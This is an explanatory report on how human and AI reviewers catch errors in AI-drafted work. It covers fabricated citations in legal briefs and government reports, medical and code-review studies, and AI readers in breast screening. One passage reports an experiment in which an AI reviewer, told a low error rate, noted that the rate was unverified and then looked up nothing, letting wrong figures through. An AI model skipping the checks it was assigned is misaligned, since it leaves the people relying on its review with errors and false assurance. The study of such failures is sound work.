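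| Deloitte's report for the Australian government, July 2025 | Deloitte | Deloitte's own reviewers and the department that commissioned it | A university researcher | Deloitte admitted it |
| KPMG's report on the benefits of AI, 2025 | KPMG | Unknown | GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software | Outsiders inferred it |
| South Africa's draft AI policy, April 2026 | The communications department | Cabinet | The news outlet News24 | The minister thought it likely |
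| US health department's teen-pregnancy funding notices, June 2026 | Unnamed officials | Unknown | A lawyer for the organisations suing | The judge inferred it |

### An outline that passed between two law firms

Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jackie Lacey in a lawsuit against her insurer, State Farm. In April 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over evidence, asked both sides for a short brief about files that State Farm wanted to keep confidential. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published his later sanctions order with the lawyers' sworn statements attached, so more is known about this case than about the other four.

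Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was busy preparing for another trial. He used three AI tools to prepare an outline and emailed it to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates without mentioning the AI. The associate wrote the brief and verified the cases he had found himself in Westlaw, a legal database, but not the ones in Copeland's outline. Wilner later found that about 9 of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations attributed to real cases were false.

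All three lawyers thought somebody checked the citations, but they had different ideas about when. The associate, who used to work at Ellis George, believed the outline's cases were "already cite checked" when he received them. The K&L Gates partner gave only general comments and presumed a check would follow when Copeland's firm prepared the brief for filing. Copeland assumed the check had taken place by then. Wilner could punish the lawyers, so each had a reason to play down his own part, but Wilner accepted their accounts.

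As at Minot, the failure had little to do with how well people checked. When Wilner ordered a full check, Copeland and the K&L Gates partner each listed the same ten citations that needed correcting, including a nonexistent case that Wilner had not asked about. (They had compared notes, so the lists were not independent.)

The K&L Gates lawyers trusted the outline because they had worked with Copeland for years. That would have been fairly reasonable if he had done the research by hand, because a lawyer who writes down a volume and page number has normally looked the case up. An AI tool can supply those details for a case that does not exist, but the lawyers did not know he had used one, so they could not allow for this. Wilner wrote that sending them the material without disclosing the AI use had "put those professionals in harm's way".

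Both firms had taken some precautions. Copeland had attended a training session on one of the tools, had read the state bar's guidance on AI, and knew he had a duty to double-check sources. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using such tools without training, but that could not stop them from receiving AI-generated research by email.

The lawyers also missed errors after being warned. Wilner received the brief at about noon, looked up several of the cases and emailed the lawyers at about four o'clock to say that he could not find two of the items as cited. Two hours later they sent a new version that replaced those two but left at least half a dozen other errors. The K&L Gates partner said he had been confident that the problem went no further. If Wilner looked up six citations, for example, and found two false, the lawyers should have expected about seven more among the other 21 at that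 rate.

Wilner found the false cases persuasive and said he had almost put them into a judicial order. State Farm's lawyers could not have warned him, because both sides filed their briefs at the same time. He threw out Lacey's briefs, refused her the evidence she wanted and ordered her law firms to pay $31,100. Wilner blamed the AI tools for the errors, though Copeland was not sure whether a tool had returned false information or he had miscopied some of what it returned.

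### How Deloitte's footnotes went wrong

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth A$440,000, according to SightsIn Plus' *Deloitte to refund Australian government over AI errors*. Christopher Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, found invented references and a misquoted court judgment in the final report. On 22 August 2025 the *Australian Financial Review* asked Deloitte about four academic sources, including an article attributed to Terry Carney, the tribunal member who had ruled against Robodebt.

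Deloitte (2025) wrote to Australia's finance department to explain the errors. After finishing the review but before issuing the report, its team had used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations". The staff gave the AI their full list of sources and the draft citations, and told it to follow a style guide.

If that account is right, the AI introduced the false references at a stage when a reviewer would expect changes to punctuation and formatting, but not to the sources. An expert who had approved an earlier draft might never have seen the final footnotes. The risky step was asking the AI to "complete" the citations, since a model given only a surname and a year may invent the rest.

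Deloitte said in its letter that staff had been trained to compare AI output with the source materials, and that their review "corrected some errors" but missed others. Six weeks later Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to DEWR because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements could be true if somebody read the footnotes without looking up the sources, but Deloitte didn't explain in either one who reviewed the footnotes or how. Deloitte also had a reason to play down the AI's part, because the government was considering whether the affair counted as a "Significant Event" under its contract.

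DEWR had agreed to let Deloitte analyse the welfare system's code with a ChatGPT-based tool, but Deloitte's letter mentions no such agreement about footnotes. The corrected report says that Deloitte used the department's own AI tool for "traceability and documentation gaps", according to the newspaper article reproduced in *Deloitte AI report* (2025). Few readers would gather from this that AI had also altered the references.

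DEWR told Deloitte in a letter, published as *Targeted Compliance Framework*, that it had "expected the highest level of quality assurance". The department had commissioned the report as independent assurance, which probably made its own staff less inclined to check the footnotes.

Here too, the first complaint did not uncover all the errors. Emails in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* show that the newspaper wrote again five days later about mistakes in the report's court citations. Deloitte found more when it checked the report again. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* describes how the firm agreed to a partial refund. The department published a corrected report in October 2025 and replaced it with another in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

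### Cabinet approval in South Africa

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March and 1 April 2026, and the communications department published it for comment on 10 April (Nozulela, 2026, *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*). News24 reported on 25 April that the draft cited made-up research. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it the next day. At least 10% of the academic references were fictitious, according to DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026).

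Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes a statement calling AI-generated citations the "most plausible explanation", but Malatsi did not say that anyone had admitted using AI. He blamed a serious failure of quality control in his department and promised to hold those responsible to account. It is not clear who wrote the reference list or whether anyone was assigned to check it.

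Cabinet's approval probably did almost nothing to catch the false references. Ministers decide whether they want a policy and would normally take its reference list on trust, as Alan Tudge did with Robodebt's legality. Review continued after Cabinet, when the department published the draft so that outsiders could criticise it. Within 15 days they had exposed the fake sources, before the policy took effect.

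### Seven footnotes on "body literacy"

On 23 June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications for teen-pregnancy prevention grants. The notices required every programme to teach "body literacy", which HHS described as helping young people understand how their bodies work when healthy. By law, three quarters of the money must go to copying programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, so HHS needed evidence, and it offered seven footnotes in the notices.

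Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the counties and organisations that sued HHS, looked up all seven articles. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), she found that two did not seem to exist, and three had real authors but were attributed to journals that had never published them. She did not challenge the other two.

On 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the notices cited studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions", which he called a hallmark of AI-generated citations. He inferred the use of AI from the pattern of errors and did not find that any particular official had used it. HHS had earlier maintained in its *Defendants' Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that it "considered the available evidence", but it did not mention the footnotes when arguing that the policy was reasonable.

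That filing describes who would review the applications: federal staff, an independent panel, the Office of Population Affairs, a senior appointee and a grants officer. It does not explain who reviewed the notices, so it is unclear whether several officials overlooked the false footnotes or no one was supposed to check them.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) blocked HHS from carrying out the policy while the case continues, but granted only part of the plaintiffs' request. Cooper did not restore about $67 million in grants that HHS had already cancelled, Common Dreams reports. The footnotes were one of several weaknesses. Cooper also objected that HHS had not explained its new criteria, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group representing the plaintiffs.

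### How outsiders found the errors

Most of these discoveries required little expertise. Wilner searched Westlaw for a citation, then for the parties' names, and found no such case. Anyone with access to a library catalogue can check an academic article in much the same way.

Looking up a random sample of references would have been enough to expose some of these documents. If 10% of a report's references are fictitious, a reviewer who looks up ten at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one fake, and a reviewer who looks up twenty has an 88% chance. For the HHS notices, looking up two of the seven footnotes at random would have revealed a problem 95% of the time.

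The outsiders had reasons to look that the insiders lacked. Talmor's clients stood to gain if the government's evidence collapsed, and Wilner had to decide whether the cases supported Lacey's argument. GPTZero also benefits from publicity about AI errors. *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of hallucinations* (Moon, 2026) describes an investigation of the KPMG report, and *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of them* (Hale, 2026) cites GPTZero's warning that such citations are becoming more common. Readers don't have to trust GPTZero, because they can search for the references themselves. But searching can't reveal who at KPMG reviewed the report, so the case does little to explain why review fails.

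A quick search catches only the most obvious errors. A checker who searched for one of HHS's three misattributed articles might have found a similar title by the same authors, corrected the journal's name and moved on. Someone had to read the real article to discover that it did not support the claim. One article that HHS cited on "adolescent sexual decision-making" was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners. Public Citizen (2026) made the same point in its brief for the plaintiffs. Most of the faulty citations in Lacey's brief were to real cases, and only someone who opened the judgment could see that a quotation was false.

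Even a subject expert's sources may go unchecked. In a lawsuit, Minnesota's attorney general filed a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford expert on AI. Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* reports that Hancock admitted that he had drafted it with GPT-4o and that it cited two nonexistent articles and named the wrong authors for a third. A lawyer who hires an expert might reasonably expect him to know the literature, so his references are easy to leave unchecked.

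### How common are invented sources?

As with wrong payments, famous failures don't show what share of errors reviewers catch, because the public rarely hears about a fake reference that an editor deletes before publication.

Most of the available figures describe a single document. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) describes a 2025 federal health report with 522 footnotes. At least 21 of them (4%) had dead links, which are weak evidence of invention because web pages often move. However, some of the studies the report cited did not exist.

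Court cases can be used to count AI inventions that were caught, but not to calculate how often they occur in filings. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of cases in which a court dealt with material that AI had invented. It had more than 500 entries by late 2025. That is a small number compared with the millions of documents that courts receive each year, but the database includes only inventions that somebody noticed and a judge mentioned. The problem continued into 2026. *State Farm Attys Admit Filing Motions Full Of AI Hallucinations* (Capriel, 2026) reports that in August a law firm representing State Farm admitted that its motions in a case cited nonexistent decisions.

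In academic publishing, GPTZero searched the roughly 4,800 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025 and confirmed invented references in about 50, or 1%. Several reviewers had read each paper. But the figure leaves out any fake references that reviewers caught, so it does not show what share they caught. The rate may also be different for government documents, because computer scientists may use AI more than officials do or know its weaknesses better.

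The older cases may be a poor guide to current AI systems. Deloitte's in-house tool ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed. A better model may invent fewer sources, but reviewers may then check its references less often.

People also cited false sources long before they had AI. The publisher Elsevier once put a made-up article, "The art of writing a scientific article", in its instructions to authors as an example of how to format a reference. In 2017 Anne-Wil Harzing, who studies academic publishing, reported that nearly 400 papers had cited it. Many authors had probably left the example in their reference lists by accident, and neither reviewers nor editors had removed it.

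Real sources that don't support the claim are much more common than invented ones. In 2015 Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge combined studies of medical journals and estimated that about 25% of references misrepresented the work they cited in some way, and about 12% did so seriously. So HHS's use of a study of adults to support a claim about adolescents could easily have been a human mistake. The two articles that don't seem to exist are much stronger evidence that somebody used AI.

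## How many errors in AI drafts do people catch, and what would a second person add?

Published failures show that errors in AI drafts can get past reviewers, but not how often. To measure that, researchers give people drafts containing errors whose locations the researchers already know.

### What one reviewer catches

In April 2025, *npj Digital Medicine* published a test of this kind by Biro and colleagues, who asked 20 primary-care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening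 complication of diabetes.

On average, each doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to adequately correct each of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected them all. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

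Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. For each draft, at least four other doctors therefore edited the text but left the error in, so a record of edits is poor evidence that a reviewer checked the draft.

The study had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it can't show whether the drafts caused the misses. A busy doctor might have overlooked the ketoacidosis anyway. In practice, doctors can also ignore the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found in the logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. This protects patients more if the professionals reject drafts for bad content than if they reject them for clumsy wording.

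People can catch many more of the errors in other kinds of draft. According to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A person checking a dictated note may remember the conversation, and a misheard word often looks out of place. Omissions are harder to spot, according to the same paper, because the reader must notice that something is missing. Two of the four faulty replies to patients had omissions.

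### Judging first or starting from the draft

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten measures, such as factual accuracy and pacing, before seeing an AI's scores and reasoning. Their instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong. The researchers had moved 26 of the AI's scores by at least two points. Participants objected to 44% of these planted errors and to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones.

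The experts rarely revised their own scores, but an expert who has already scored a video has no reason to change that score after rejecting the AI's. Dong and colleagues instead present the low revision rate as a gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. When the AI's score was a planted error, the experts revised 21% of their own scores, and about a sixth of those revisions moved towards the error. The planted errors therefore misled the experts in only about 4% of cases, perhaps because the experts had made up their minds before they saw the AI's answer.

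The doctors started from the draft instead, as did the 30 beginners in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026). The beginners wrote audio descriptions, the narration that describes what is on the screen for blind viewers. In one AI draft, the instruction was to turn a sheet of origami paper 45 degrees, but the video showed 90, and only 1 of 13 editors corrected the error. Another draft gave the wrong position for a circle on a diagram of a neuron, and only 2 of 15 editors revised it.

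This study did include people working without a draft. Both AI drafts describing a cooking video left out an on-screen instruction to add baking powder. The instruction was included by 14 of the 16 people who wrote their own descriptions, but only 5 of the 8 editing the better draft added it, as did 1 of the 6 editing a poor draft that needed many other corrections. The samples are small and cover a single instruction, but a draft may make people miss something they would have noticed on their own. The better drafts also cut the average time per video from 38 minutes to 14, so few volunteers would want to work without them.

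### What a second doctor would add

Biro and colleagues did not test pairs of doctors, so the figures in this table are calculated by assuming that one doctor misses 70% of faulty drafts. That rate is close to the study's result.

| Second doctor | Faulty drafts that get past both |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Independent of the first | 49% |
| As much overlap as the nurses in Westbrook's trial (correlation 0.25) | 54% |
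| High dependence in the nuclear handbook (correlation 0.5) | 60% |
| Independent, but each doctor catches a quarter fewer errors because of loafing | 60% |
| Always agrees with the first | 70% |

The doctors worked separately, so we can also calculate how often two of them would miss the same error. Two doctors picked at random would both have missed it 41% to 55% of the time, depending on the draft. That is about the rate expected if their misses were independent, because the four errors were about equally hard to catch. If the errors had varied more in difficulty, two doctors would have missed the same ones more often than independence predicts. Two people picked at random from the 13 who edited the origami draft would both have missed the wrong angle 85% of the time.

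A second doctor would probably add more here than most of the loafing experiments suggest. If each doctor would catch 30% of errors alone, each one's rate would have to fall by roughly half, to 16%, before the pair caught no more than one doctor working alone. People in the loafing experiments typically checked only about a quarter less. But it would still take seven independent doctors to catch 90% of the faulty drafts, so a hospital would do better to find out why each doctor misses so many.

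### When the maker is an AI

In an ordinary maker-checker control, a clerk reads the invoice and makes an entry, which the checker then reviews. If an AI makes the entry, the checker may be the first person to look at the invoice. A firm that replaces the clerk with an AI and keeps one checker has gone from two people to one, even if its log still lists a maker and a checker. Adding a second reviewer would only bring the number of people back to two.

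Errors in AI drafts may also be harder to notice. A colleague who is unsure of something often leaves a vague sentence, a gap or a question in the margin, but an AI draft usually reads just as fluently where it is wrong. Because every reviewer lacks these clues, two reviewers should miss more of the same errors, though nobody seems to have measured how many more.

Two reviewers who lack the same knowledge will also miss the same errors, whoever wrote the draft. In one of the videos Dong and colleagues used, the narrator put DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI caught the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. If each expert had had an independent 44% chance of catching it, all 12 would have missed it about 1 time in 1,000.

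Good AI drafts can also make errors too rare to hold a reviewer's attention. Biro and colleagues suggest that this dulled the doctors' vigilance, but four faulty drafts out of 18 is hardly rare. Errors can be much rarer, as in Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026), where a small AI model wrote 140 short financial briefs without an error.

An AI can produce more drafts than people have time to read. The New York health system's AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered.

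### How much checking pays

Lijo models how long a sensible reviewer should spend on a draft. In the model, a share q of drafts contain an error, which takes κ minutes to find on average. If the reviewer is equally likely to find it in any minute of looking, the chance that he still hasn't found it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). An error he finds takes R minutes to repair, while one he misses takes up c minutes of somebody's time later.

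After V minutes of checking, a share q × e^(−V/κ) of drafts still contain an undetected error. Another minute finds 1/κ of those errors and saves c − R minutes on each, so further checking saves time overall only until the remaining share falls to κ/(c − R). If an error takes 5 minutes to find (κ), 10 to repair (R) and 600 to deal with later (c), that share is 5/590, or 0.85% of drafts.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Drafts released with an error |
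|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

As the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, the reviewer saves time but releases just as many errors. His detection rate falls from 96% to 58%, although he is doing what he should. A falling detection rate is therefore not always a sign of careless review, and an employer should also count the errors that get through.

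But the reviewer has to know the error rate. If 20% of drafts are faulty but he believes that only 2% are, he checks for 4.3 minutes and releases errors in 8.5% of drafts, ten times as many as he should. He appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but each one takes about 33 minutes more once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. To justify not checking at all, a firm would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors, which would make it 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

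In the model, if the first reviewer stops at the right moment, a second reviewer who searches in the same way finds errors in at most 0.85% of the drafts she receives, too few to justify her time. She is useful if the first reviewer trusted the AI too much or lost concentration, or if she can recognise errors that he would never have found.

Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers. One AI checked briefs from another, each containing nine figures that it could look up in company filings. It was told that a lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error lost 10 hours. In one experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a planted error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no errors got through. When he told it 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Warning it to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews,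 the AI noted that the 3% rate was unverified and then looked up nothing.

This is good evidence that a false reputation for accuracy can make an AI reviewer careless. It is not direct evidence about people, who seldom know the exact cost of a lookup or a mistake. The AI reviewer also corrected every error its lookups exposed, so it missed only what it had not looked at, whereas people can look straight at an error and miss it.

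### Checking circuit boards after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students in Berlin search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others double-checked boards that a robot arm appeared to have already inspected and marked for defects. The researchers had staged the robot's inspection. Its marks were complete for the first 240 images but left out 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80.

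Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students following the robot found 3.3. The screen blurred each image except around the mouse pointer, so the researchers could track where people looked. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board and said they had tried hard. They also took about the same time, so an employer who measured only time spent on each board would have missed the difference in defects found.

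The evidence is modest. Judging from the published test statistic, chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time. The study also can't separate trust in the robot from the effect of rare errors, because the students following the robot had searched 240 boards without finding any defect it had missed.

Even so, the less attentive students helped. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and a student checking its work raised the total to about 94. A student working alone found about 77. A person and a machine together therefore did better than either alone, whereas pairs of people monitoring a machine have sometimes done no better than one person.

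### Who reviews AI-written code?

Software companies have the most experience reviewing large numbers of AI drafts. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews the change before it takes effect. AI agents now write whole pull requests.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted changes written by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people. But they also cite a study by Yu and others, which found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

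For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the change was the developer who gave the agent its task. The equivalent figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. That developer is an independent checker if the AI counts as the maker, but if the developer counts as the maker, nobody else has checked the work. According to Agarwal and colleagues, this choice alone determines whether AI-written code appears to get more independent review than human-written code or less.

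In another sample of GitHub projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written changes had no recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed 59% of the rest. Many human-written changes go unreviewed too. In projects that had both kinds, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. The reviews differed more in content. About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with less than 2% on human-written changes.

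Both studies count reviews, not the errors that reviewers caught, and companies' own accounts have the same weakness. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that the volume of code at the software company Salesforce rose by about 30% and that changes regularly exceeded 1,000 lines. Yet the time reviewers spent on the largest changes levelled off or even fell. Appajodu and Boyapati conclude that reviewers were no longer properly engaging with the code, though they also present the review tool that Salesforce built in response.

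Lijo's model gives an idea of how many more errors this could let through. If a change doubles in length and the reviewer spends no more time on it, each line gets half as much time. A reviewer who used to catch 60% of the errors would then catch only 37%.

In response to a series of outages, Amazon now requires its junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The company already had ordinary code review, so this is close to a real-world trial of an extra reviewer. To measure what the extra reviewer adds, Amazon would have to count the faulty changes that senior engineers stop after ordinary review has passed them.

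### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare how many errors one human reviewer catches and how many two catch in the same AI drafts. Breast screening studies compare different combinations of people and AI, but the AI in those studies reads scans instead of writing drafts.

Such an experiment could be small. If one doctor catches 30% of planted errors and an independent pair catches 51%, each group would need roughly 80 chances to catch an error for an 80% probability of detecting the difference. Biro's study had 80, with 20 doctors each reviewing four faulty drafts. A new study could give the same drafts to 20 doctors working alone and 20 pairs in which neither doctor sees the other's review, ideally with a few more in each group because some doctors are much more careful than others. A third group, in which the second doctor sees the first one's approval, would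 show how much of the benefit remains in the kind of review most organisations use.

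## What happens when an AI takes one of the two reviewers' places?

In breast screening, several large studies have compared two human reviewers with one person and an AI on the same scans.

### How breast screening reveals missed cancers

Britain's screening programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every three years. Two trained readers each decide whether the woman should return for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases where both readers want to recall the woman.

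A wrong payment may never be discovered, but a missed cancer is often found later, when the woman notices a lump or has her next mammogram. Researchers can then return to the earlier scan and see which reviewers, if any, had flagged it. But not every cancer found later was a reader's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the scans of 119 Swiss women whose cancers were found between screenings. Even in hindsight, they could see signs of cancer in the scans of only 37 women (31%).

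### What arbitration removes

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 50,000 women from two London centres. One arm kept the original decisions of the two people who read each scan. In the other arm, a Google AI replaced the second person. For both arms, 22 readers working in pairs settled the cases that needed arbitration. The AI could not process about 9% of the scans, which left 45,602 women for the comparison.

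After arbitration, a person paired with the AI had caught 49.2% of the cancers, and two people had caught 48.0%. Both figures are low because the total includes cancers that came to light up to 39 months later. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.7 percentage points worse with the AI to 3.2 points better. Statisticians call this result "noninferior", meaning it rules out a loss larger than a limit set in advance, here five points.

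The table gives the number of cancers flagged, calculated from the published percentages. Before arbitration, a case counts as flagged if either reader flagged it.

| | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before arbitration | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
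| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| False alarms per 1,000 women without cancer | 87 | 35 | 118 | 32 |

The person and the AI had a lead of 70 cancers before arbitration and 9 after it. Arbitration reduced the share of between-screening cancers flagged from 32.4% to 8.8%, and raised specificity (the share of women without cancer who are not recalled) from 88.2% to 96.8%. A further human layer can therefore remove correct detections as well as false alarms.

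Arbitration was still useful with the AI in place. The arbiters ruled out about 3,900 false alarms and 117 women who had a cancer or later developed one. Those 117 were only about 1 in 34 of the women ruled out, compared with 1 in 5 of the women recalled. But for cancers that surfaced later, the arbiters could hardly tell the AI's correct warnings from its false ones. They overruled it on 80 of the roughly 105 later cancers it had flagged (76%) and on 2,307 of the 3,124 false alarms they considered (74%).

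Some of those 80 warnings were right only by luck. Warren and colleagues knew the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women whose cancers the AI had flagged and the arbiters had dismissed. (The 93 include 13 cancers from the original screening.) In 36 of the 84, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbiters had good reason to dismiss the warning. In another 20, it had marked other spots as well as the cancer. The arbiters could often compare a scan with the woman's previous one, which the AI could not do, and a spot that has not changed in three years looks harmless. It is also uncertain how many of these cancers further tests would have confirmed at the time.

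Replacing the second reader moved some of the work to the arbiters. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at one centre and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time would still fall by 36% and 44%.

### When the AI reads first

Arbiters may discount a warning because it comes from a machine. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested how radiologists in Strasbourg treat an AI's opinion. Either an AI or one of five radiologists first marked suspicious areas on scans of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. In this open sequential review, four other radiologists then saw the marks and made the final decision. For half of the cases, they were also told whether the marks came from an AI or a radiologist.

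The first readers missed a cancer in 52 of 1,760 readings, each covering one breast. The second readers caught 20 of these but dismissed 13 cancers that the first readers had correctly marked, a net gain of only seven. They helped more with false alarms, removing 193 of 394 and adding 55.

The AI had marked all 13 cancers that the second readers dismissed. On its own, the AI caught 83.6% of cancers, almost the same as the 84.3% caught by the radiologists who read first. After the second reading, detection was 90.7% with a radiologist first and 85.2% with the AI first. If the second readers had accepted those 13 findings, the AI-first figure would have been about 92%.

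The same suspicion also helped second readers correct mistakes. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader would get the case right were about twice as high if the AI had made the mistake. Second readers corrected the AI in 19.1% of cases when they knew it had read first and in 13.6% when they did not, which is the opposite of automation bias. Knowing did not make them noticeably more likely to reject correct findings, since seven of the 13 dismissals happened when they knew and six when they did not.

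Final accuracy was nevertheless lower with the AI first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0% with a radiologist first. Only 74.0% of the AI's own readings were correct, compared with 84.5% of the radiologists', because the AI raised far more false alarms. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the final results of the AI-first pairs as the AI's own.) A stricter alarm threshold might narrow that gap. Radiologists may behave differently in ordinary screening, because fewer than 1 in 100 of the women they see there have cancer.

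### Adding an AI, or using it to direct the readers

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) kept both radiologists and added an AI in the screening of 15,356 women in Germany. The radiologists saw its results only at a consensus meeting, held to discuss every case that any of the three had flagged. Of the 115 cancers, the AI found 10 that neither radiologist had flagged, and it missed 13. Adding the AI raised the number of cases discussed from 1,403 to 2,264, and the programme recalled 149 more women, about 15 for each extra cancer found.

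Lehnen and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if the AI had replaced one radiologist. The pair would have flagged 110 or 111 of the 115 cancers, compared with 105 for two radiologists. The AI seems to have helped mainly by missing fewer cancers, not necessarily by being more independent. It missed 13, while the average radiologist missed 27. If all misses had been independent, two radiologists would together have missed about 6 cancers and a radiologist with the AI about 3. The actual numbers were 10 and 4 or 5, so both kinds of pair missed about one and a half times as many as they would have if misses were independent. These numbers are small and leave out any cancer that all three readers missed.

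The AI and the radiologists differed in which cancers they missed. The AI caught 13 of 14 lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, while the average radiologist caught 7. But four of the AI's 13 misses were triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, and all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows slowly. Counting cancers without considering their type may therefore make the AI look better than it is.

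In Germany's PRAIM study, the AI's strongest alerts appeared only after a radiologist had judged a scan to be normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software showed 2,233 of these alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, although the other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. It is unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts involved cancer.

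Screening with the AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. However, radiologists chose which scans to read with the software, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustments. The software also labelled more than half of all scans "normal" before radiologists read them. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a scan with this label and 30 seconds on one the software left unclassified. Spending less time is sensible if the label is right, but it could also lead them to miss a cancer.

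Sweden's MASAI trial is stronger evidence because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard double reading. The AI sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the others to one, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that screening with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with double reading, and cut the number of readings by 44%.

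*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results, which include cancers that appeared within two years of screening. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of all the cancers and standard double reading caught 73.8%, both with a specificity of 98.5%. Screening detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards (1.55 versus 1.76), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, but the trial has not shown this.

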